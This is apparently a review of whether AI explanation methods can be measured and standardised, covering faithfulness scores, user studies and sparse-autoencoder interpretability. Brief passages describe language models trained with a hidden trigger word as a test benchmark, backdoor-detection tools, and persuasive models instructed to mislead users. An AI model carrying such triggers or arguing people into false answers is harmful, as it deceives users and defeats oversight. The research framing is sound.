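Explanation A correctly gives the drop in output from removing each feature alone (12, 3, 2 and 1), so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features lowers the output by 19, to 1, so it does badly on sufficiency.

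Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria, including the insertion score, in a common form. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria share a standard of accuracy but apply it to different claims. A list of important features could mean that these features were enough to produce the result or that the result depended on them, without specifying which. If that is right, better measurement won't remove the disagreement, because somebody has to decide what the list means.

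Ordinary data produce similar conflicts. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared feature ablation, Kernel SHAP and LIME on 32 datasets. Feature ablation resets one feature at a time and records how much the output changes. For one typical group of models, Faithfulness Estimate, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.85 for ablation, 0.44 for Kernel SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. On Selectivity, a score of the deletion type, the methods got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 respectively. A bank choosing by the first score would pick ablation, but the second would give it no reason to prefer any of the three.

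Pereira and colleagues suspect that ablation does so well on the first score because ablation and the score alter the features in much the same way. If so, the score largely compares the method with itself. This would be harmless if a committee had decided that it wanted to know the effect of resetting one feature, but the committee could then require ablation and skip the score.

### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

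Shanklin and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating explanations should state their criterion in full and justify it for the intended use. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed selecting those reasons with Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the baseline.

Applicants want the notice to explain why they fell short of approval, so the baseline should be someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. A lender that followed the illustration might tell people where they fell short of this stronger applicant, which is less useful to them.

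How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the credit usage figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

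Ranking factors by what each would achieve alone is no better as a general rule. It gives no credit to either problem when either is enough for a refusal, as with the missed payments and debt in the lender example. Shanklin and colleagues' proposal rules out some criteria but leaves open the choice among the defensible ones that remain, and they did not test it with applicants or auditors. Still, the proposal turns part of a technical dispute into a question that a committee could reasonably debate, since consumer groups may well have views on which reasons a letter should put first.

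### Forty-one groups and a reporting card

Researchers have made these choices in many ways. Of the 41 groups of metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, 18 directly target fidelity, its term for faithfulness, and three more do so partially. The group that includes the deletion score has 75 sources, while eight groups have only one each. The review found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity. It also did not test the metrics against each other, so a committee can't use it to determine which ones agree in practice.

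Gipiškis and Kurasova report that several papers use the same metric name for different calculations, while others use different names for the same property. Two laboratories could therefore both report a "faithfulness" of 0.8 and have measured different things. Few papers test how sensitive a new metric is to its settings or discuss why metrics disagree.

The short form they propose for new metrics, the XAI Evaluation Card, has sections on the metric's identity, the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it, and its relationship to other metrics. According to the sample card, which covers the deletion score, the result depends heavily on the baseline, and the score can mislead when features are correlated because the model may use a redundant feature that is still present. The card recommends deletion over insertion when the two conflict and the aim is to find the features a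 model needs.

Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that such cards don't resolve the disputes, but a committee could require them anyway. The form may need a few more fields, because it has no place for the score's formula or for whether a high or low score is better. The sample card describes a good result as a "high" deletion score, although a low score is better under the original definition. A laboratory that got the direction wrong would pass the worst explanations.

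### Benchmarks with known answers

Many researchers try to avoid these disputes by testing explanations against a correct answer. Such tests form the largest group in *Unifying VXAI*, with 119 sources. In some of them, people mark the relevant part of a picture, and researchers check whether the explanation highlights the same part. That mostly measures whether an explanation looks sensible. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful explanation will highlight the snow and lose points because people marked the dog.

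A stricter approach is to build the model too. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand so that each follows one known rule. They compare this to unit tests, which check one piece of software behaviour at a time. One network adds up weighted features. In another, some features cancel others, much as taking a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In a third, one feature changes how much another matters, as when salary counts for more at some ages than at others.

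Nearly every method was exactly right on the weighted sum, but none was best at everything. When features interacted, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000, against 0.073 for a sampling version of Shapley values. When features cancelled each other, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175, about three times that of the Shapley method (0.055). A committee could use these results to decide which methods to avoid for which kinds of model, provided it knew which kind it was dealing with.

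The benchmark also revealed a software fault. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an average error of 62.9 on a test that it should have passed easily. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place. Correcting the placement reduced the error to zero. Buyers of explanation tools would want to know about such a fault, and testers can find it without agreeing on what faithfulness means.

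Even when the model is fully known, the correct answers depend on the choice of baseline. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. For the lender's model, 3*a* + 2*b*, the correct contributions are 3 and 4 if the baseline is zero, but 3 and 1 if it is the typical customer.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to models that are trained rather than built by hand. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancelling features fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while that of Kernel SHAP rose from 0.470 to 0.574. These networks hadn't learned the rule perfectly, so the answer key described the data better than it described the networks.

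Lee and colleagues' image tests have the same difficulty. They trained networks to recognise objects on backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer. With a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring areas, the explanations placed more than 90% of the importance inside the object. With a vision transformer, the figure was about 70%. Either the explanation methods work less well on transformers, or the transformer relied on the background. They suspect the second, but confirming it would require knowing what the transformer actually relied on, which is the problem the benchmark was meant to avoid.

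The most encouraging result comes from language models. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions, with ablation first and Integrated Gradients last, but their scores did not carry over. Ablation scored a perfect 1.000 on the version that responded more reliably and 0.078 on the other, so a pass mark based on the first version would have failed every method on the second.

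Failing a test with a known answer is therefore good evidence against a method, at least for the behaviour tested, but passing is much weaker evidence that the method will correctly explain the bank's network. Lee and colleagues accept that their results may not represent real-world performance.

### The scores against the six conditions

None of these approaches meets all six conditions for a measurable standard, though their weaknesses differ.

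| Condition | Deletion and insertion | Randomisation checks | Known-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined measurand | Yes, once someone fixes the baseline | Yes, the change in the explanation | Yes, relative to a baseline |
| Known answer | No, for ordinary networks | Only that the explanation should change | Yes, for models built by hand |
| Agreement between laboratories | Achievable if the method fixes every setting | Achievable with fixed images and models | Easiest, because anyone can rerun the same files |
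| Construct validity | Weak, because odd inputs also affect the score | Narrow, because a wrong explanation can pass | Good for the test models, doubtful for others |
| Threshold tied to a purpose | None agreed | Unclear how much change is enough | Zero error is ideal, but the tolerable error is unknown |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Weak | Weak if the test models are public |

A developer can game an evaluation without breaking any rules. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) starts from the fact that most evaluation methods have several accepted settings. A developer can search these for the one that gives a favoured explanation method its best score, or that changes how several methods compare. In the lender's case, switching the baseline from zero to the typical customer is enough to change the winner, and either choice would look respectable in a report.

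A standard could remove this freedom by fixing the settings, but developers could then design explanations to suit those settings. *Unifying VXAI* notes that some methods already build evaluation criteria into how they generate explanations.

Thresholds are the least developed part of scoring explanations. *Unifying VXAI* reports that few metrics come with any indication of what counts as a good score, and suggests comparing explanations with random ones for now. A bank whose letters score no better than random reasons should certainly fail, but beating random reasons is a minimal requirement. A Selectivity of 0.50 doesn't show how often a letter would mislead an applicant. Measuring that requires studies of people who receive explanations and have to act on them.

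## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations often help a little, but usually much less than the AI system's advice does. How much they help depends on what people need them for. A loan officer who reads an explanation of the model's output might become better at predicting its output for the next applicant (*understanding*). The officer might also approve fewer bad loans and refuse fewer good customers (*better decisions*). *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The refused applicant needs to be able to challenge the refusal if the bank has made a mistake (*contestability*).

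An explanation can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse, so a study that measures only one provides little evidence about the rest.

### Understanding a model without deciding better

In two experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who saw a simple model's full workings got better at predicting its output, but their own estimates didn't improve, and they were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST also known as NIST IR 8367, cites this work and attributes the problem to information overload.

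Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

### What DARPA learned from 12,700 participants

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. DARPA therefore wanted to measure how explanations affected people as well as how the models performed. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, and a researcher guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiment.

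DARPA originally planned to test the teams' techniques on common problems, which might have produced something like a standard test, but it dropped the plan in favour of a wider range of problems. The evaluators developed a scoring system, but it graded the design of user studies, including their tasks, participants and measures. A well-designed study could score highly even if the explanations it tested were useless.

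Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's last manager, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That last lesson is hard to reconcile with the two experiments from 2021, and the slides give no effect sizes to help resolve the conflict.

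In one of the programme's studies, radiologists looked at chest images alongside examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is useful for checking the algorithm, but patients benefit more when radiologists can tell whether they have the condition.

When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations. They also thought that measures of an explanation's effectiveness still needed to be well established and easy for developers to use. Three years later, NIST gave much the same reason for its third-tier ranking.

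### How much explanations add to advice

The best recent summary of the evidence on decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between possible answers, such as whether a review was genuine. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

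People who received AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people who worked alone (*g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received advice without explanations (*g* = 0.09). Most of the first difference could therefore be due to the advice. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the first difference would be about six points and the second about one.

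Even that one point may be an overestimate. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

The average effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different output. A committee therefore couldn't use these results to justify requiring one type over another.

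Haag also couldn't test whether more valid explanations helped people more, partly because most studies didn't report the measures needed. These 33 studies can't show whether explanations that score higher on deletion or similar proxy tests lead to better decisions, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use those tests in a standard.

The meta-analysis covers accuracy but not decision time, confidence or long-term learning. It also excludes studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so it isn't evidence about whether explanations help people understand the model.

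### Trials with medical specialists

Many user studies recruit members of the public online, who may have little reason to study an explanation carefully. Several experiments have tested medical specialists, who are a more demanding audience. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes one experiment with neurosurgeons, and rates only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations written in terms that dermatologists use. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from a language model.

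| Participants | Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy over AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Read 25 brain scans | Heat map of important pixels | 0.8 percentage points (87.7% to 88.5%), not significant |
| 76 dermatologists | Diagnose melanoma | Dermatologist-like explanation | 2.8 points (79.9% to 82.7%) |
| 101 radiologists, in four groups | Diagnose 20 cases from a description and images | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points |

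Nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the AI's prediction, which raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% before they saw a heat map. The dermatologists' average gain was significant, but while 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In both studies, the same people worked with and without explanations, so practice may have affected the results. Haag excluded such studies for that reason.

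The radiology trial avoided the problem by randomly assigning each radiologist to a single group. One group had no AI help, while the others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the advice came from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

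Some of this advantage probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so the group that saw its reasoning received correct diagnoses in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the group that got a bare diagnosis. The reasoning still had a significant benefit when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction left fewer cases and removed some of those where the advice mattered most.

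Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, 30% of radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed the diagnosis, compared with 25% to 31% of those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning did seem to make radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list were misled far more often, following a wrong leading diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. A hospital choosing between formats would want to know this, even if it never learned why the results differed.

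Studies outside medicine have also reported positive findings. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with AI advice and explanations about its fairness. Their decisions were slightly more accurate, and less biased on most measures, than those of people working alone. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, and according to the paper, it is unclear why people behaved more fairly.

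### Relying on the model at the right moments

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines *over-reliance* to include accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

Researchers often combine the two mistakes into a single score, the share of cases in which someone follows good advice or rejects bad advice. If the advice is usually right, this score can rise just because people follow it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants received explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants followed it more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

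A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a loan officer follows a share *f* of the model's advice at random, and the model is right in 75% of cases. The officer's score is

**0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.25 + 0.5*f***

An officer who follows 74% of the model's advice scores 62%, and one who follows 84% scores 67%. An officer who follows all of it without reading any applications scores 75%. If the model were right only 40% of the time, following more of its advice would lower the score. A user test should therefore report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. An explanation improves judgement only if it widens the gap between these two rates.

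Giving people something to check may be one way to widen it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main approaches to reducing over-reliance. One is to encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. The other is to help them understand the system and its reliability, for instance through explanations. At the bank, the first approach could mean showing the loan officer the payment records as well as the model's reasons.

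### Why satisfaction and trust are poor measures

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than finding out whether it helped them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reviewed 229 texts and identified four main groups of outcomes, one of which is trust and reliance. But an explanation can raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. The bank's letter about the size of the loan would probably satisfy many applicants, even though loan size had nothing to do with the model's estimate.

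*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested the effect of explanations using a model that was unfair by race and gender. Participants who received all the explanatory material gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who received the least. The two groups with the most material were also the most likely to call the model fair and the least likely to notice that it was unfair. A bank that judged its explanations by customer trust would have counted the additional material as an improvement.

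Language models make the problem worse, because they can write a fluent argument for almost anything. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models' arguments persuaded people to accept false answers to science questions, and that arguments for true answers were not significantly more persuasive. People became more wary of a model with a poor record, but not nearly wary enough. Those who noticed that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

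People also tend to judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants flawed step-by-step explanations. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and many who missed the error reported high trust. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a related effect, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice encourages unearned trust in the system.

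Ratings can also fail to reflect real differences. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy was almost ten points higher with the best format than with the worst.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chatbot that explained an AI system's advice, and its results suggest that a test of understanding is a better measure than trust. Participants who trusted the system more were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. The two effects cancelled out, so trust didn't predict how well people and the AI performed together. Scores on a factual test of whether people understood the role of each feature did predict it. This is only a correlation, and people who do well on the test may simply be more careful. Still, a committee that can use only a questionnaire should ask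 questions with right and wrong answers.

### Why one explanation cannot suit everyone

In NIST IR 8367, Broniatowski uses a psychological theory, *fuzzy-trace theory*, to account for why the same explanation helps one person and confuses another. The theory holds that people store information in several forms at once. A *verbatim* representation keeps the exact details, while a *gist* keeps the simple meaning. For the refused applicant, the verbatim form might be "22%, against a limit of 15%, with nine points from missed payments". The gist might be "my missed payments make me too risky at the moment". People generally prefer to base decisions on the simplest gist that still makes a useful distinction.

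Broniatowski uses the theory to support a distinction, also found in NIST's later documents, between explaining a mechanism and interpreting its output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that its computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. An engineer repairing the system wants the explanation, while most drivers want the interpretation.

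Skills and personality affect which form of explanation people can use. People with good mathematical skills get more out of percentages, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Within their own field, experts tend to rely on the gist more than beginners do because they know which details they can ignore, so they don't necessarily want more detail.

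Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability applies to everyone, but that it may be possible to define one for a particular audience, given its expected mix of skills and traits. The bank would therefore have to test its letters on people who resemble its applicants. Computer science students would be easier to recruit, but they may understand a letter that confuses other people.

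The evidence for tailoring explanations to personality is weaker than the theory suggests. *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), by the University of Cagliari research group CG3HCI, describes an experiment in which 288 people used an AI-assisted loan approval system. People with a high need for cognition did not differ significantly from the others in accuracy or mental workload. Occupation and expertise therefore seem safer ways to define an audience. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, have since set out to develop psychological measures of both concepts.

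### Contesting a decision

Suppose the missed payments in the applicant's file belong to somebody else with the same name. A letter that says "apply again once your missed payments are more than two years old" describes the model correctly, and the applicant might do well on a test of whether they understood it. But the advice relies on the file being accurate, so the applicant may spend two years waiting when they should have complained about the error.

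*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) separates these two responses. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision, for instance by paying off a loan, and contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong. The paper finds that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that looks for conditions sufficient to keep an output the same) are of limited value for contesting. The applicant whose letter names missed payments as a main reason would at least know which record to check, but would still need to see that record and reach someone with the authority to correct it, and no attribution method provides either.

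The task gets harder when an employee makes the final decision, because the applicant needs to know how the employee used the model's estimate. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), most researchers agree that contestability is an important goal, but few have specified how explanations would make it possible. Until someone does, a committee can't write a convincing test for it.

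### User tests that a standard could already include

The clearest candidate for a standard is a test for specialists who classify cases with known answers, such as radiologists reading scans. An assessor would give all the specialists the same AI advice, including many cases where it is wrong, and randomly assign them to receive it with or without explanations. The assessor would then measure how often each group follows correct advice and how often it follows wrong advice. Each medical field could decide how much extra reliance on wrong advice it would tolerate.

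The main obstacle is sample size. With two separate groups and the usual statistical conventions, reliably detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people per group. An effect of 0.3 would take about 175. No manufacturer would recruit 3,800 radiologists, so the committee would have to decide how large an effect is worth detecting. It also couldn't run one large study and apply the result to every product, because the benefit varies with the task and how the product presents its explanations.

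For loan applicants, a standard could test understanding by asking members of the public to read a refusal letter and predict how the model would treat changed applications. The test could also include an error in the applicant's file and count how many people notice it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a similar online experiment on whether different kinds of explanation help consumers judge if a credit decision is wrong. A standard could use such a test to reject confusing letters, but the test wouldn't show that a real applicant could get a wrong decision reversed.

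Engineers may be the easiest audience to test. An assessor can plant a fault in a model and count how many engineers find it with and without an explanation tool. The assessor knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to ask the engineers whether they trusted the explanation. The results of such tests apply only to the kinds of fault planted. Turek describes a tool from DARPA's programme that helped people identify image classifiers with a hidden *backdoor*, a flaw that makes the classifier go wrong whenever a certain trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors.

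## Has research on the inside of neural networks produced an agreed measure?

Research on the inside of neural networks has not produced an agreed measure. Researchers can now trace some behaviours of a neural network to parts inside it, and AI developers use their methods to investigate unwanted behaviour in their models. But researchers disagree about which parts to study, and the most popular method can list different parts each time someone runs it. Incompatible accounts of one small network can also all score perfectly on the same test.

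*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network through its internal parts and computations. LIME and SHAP change the refused applicant's details and record how the estimate moves. A mechanistic explanation would show which parts of the network turn missed payments into nine extra percentage points, and how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such explanations to trace causes and to be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong.

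The deletion score and its rivals lack a known answer for an ordinary trained network, and explanations of this kind could supply one. Engineers who knew what the bank's network computed could check an attribution against that computation.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A network's *neurons* are its smallest working units. Each one combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its *activation*. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An engineer therefore can't count on finding a neuron that stands only for missed payments and watching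 it.

One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more ideas than it has neurons by giving each idea its own combination of neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three ideas. It could activate the first neuron alone for legal citations, the second alone for Korean text, and both together for recipes. This works as long as the ideas rarely occur together, since a legal citation in Korean would activate both neurons, just as a recipe does. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it activate for two unrelated things, legal citations and recipes.

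Researchers call the underlying ideas *features*. The bank's features are the inputs to its model, so "internal feature" is clearer here.

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the model can predict the next word with certainty in that situation, but must divide its prediction equally among three words in the others. Its average error, on the logarithmic scale used to train language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two situations, the model always divides its prediction between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces error, so it favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

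### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to untangle the activations of the first. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers record one layer's activations while the model reads a large amount of text. Each word, or piece of a word, gives a list of numbers, *h*.
2. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*, with one number for each internal feature. Most of these numbers are zero.
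3. A decoder uses the few active features to rebuild an approximation of the original list, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

**‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × Σ|*zᵢ*|**

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of internal features. The researchers choose α to set the balance between them. A newer design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z*.

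The formula does not reward internal features that people can understand or that the original model relies on. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be meaningful, and it often is. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 internal features, most of which they found easier to interpret than the neurons. They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory".

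### Changing a part and observing the output

An internal feature that is active whenever the input to the bank's model includes missed payments might still have no effect on the estimate. Researchers test for an effect by *ablation*, which switches a part of the model off, or by *patching*, which copies the part's activation from one run into another.

Without the missed payments, the applicant's estimate would be 13%. An engineer could run the model on that version of the application, copy in one part's activation from the original run, and read the new estimate. If it rose to 22%, that part would be enough to carry the effect of the missed payments. If it stayed at 13%, the engineer would have to test other parts.

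Researchers can test a whole proposed algorithm in a similar way. They write down the steps they think the network follows, swap internal values between runs, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from those steps. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the expected output. It has a formula and a maximum score of 1, so it looks more like a standard measure than most other measures in this field.

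### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had neurons graded for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence.

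Part of the case comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that later improvements in network design make 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data. Cammarata also counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs acquired them through a series of related steps. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

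Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the audits behind the 90% figure are preliminary. The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether that is one job or three. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but it would matter to a committee that wanted to certify "interpretable neurons".

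In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs come from two unrelated subjects, but it has one simple effect on the output. The 1% figure covers only contributions made at the same time, so a neuron could still do different jobs in different contexts.

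Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that:

- switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%;
- a judge model, given a short description of a neuron, could predict whether a passage would activate it with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text;
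- activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, in the range where the neuron was strongly active.

The last two results are impressive because they use the description to make predictions that could fail. But random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

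Soon after, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to the first result, pointing out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. The study behind the reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each piece of text. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read a list of 286,000 labels. The reply doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

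Other researchers hold positions in between. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its results, but not in the neurons that Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap studied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as a sparse autoencoder's features, and built a method for tracing computations directly through neurons. Their result removes one reason for training an autoencoder, but it doesn't settle which parts a standard should name.

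### Two runs, different features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a *seed*. If the internal features exist in the network, different seeds should lead to mostly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders as well as possible and compared their directions. A pair counted as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions among hundreds of neurons are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to occur by chance. Only 42% of features were shared for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders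 trained on the small model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One was well described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", but the closest feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

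Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and called a feature stable if a match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if a match appeared in at most 5%. They also measured how much of the variation in the original activations each design could reconstruct.

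| Autoencoder design | Active features at a time | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstruct the activations better have fewer stable features. A committee that put reproducibility first would choose the oldest design, while one that put accurate reconstruction first would choose TopK. With more training, the unstable share of TopK's features levelled off at around 8%.

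Most of the unstable features seem to matter little. Removing stable ones did far more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the network's activity from run to run, even though the individual features differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features. The autoencoders recovered 80 almost perfectly, but the other 20, which all lay in one plane, came out differently from run to run.

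Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the most stable features from many runs to build a more reproducible autoencoder, which reconstructed the activations about as well as before. This is one of the more useful results of 2026 for anyone who wants a standard, though so far it covers only one layer of one old model.

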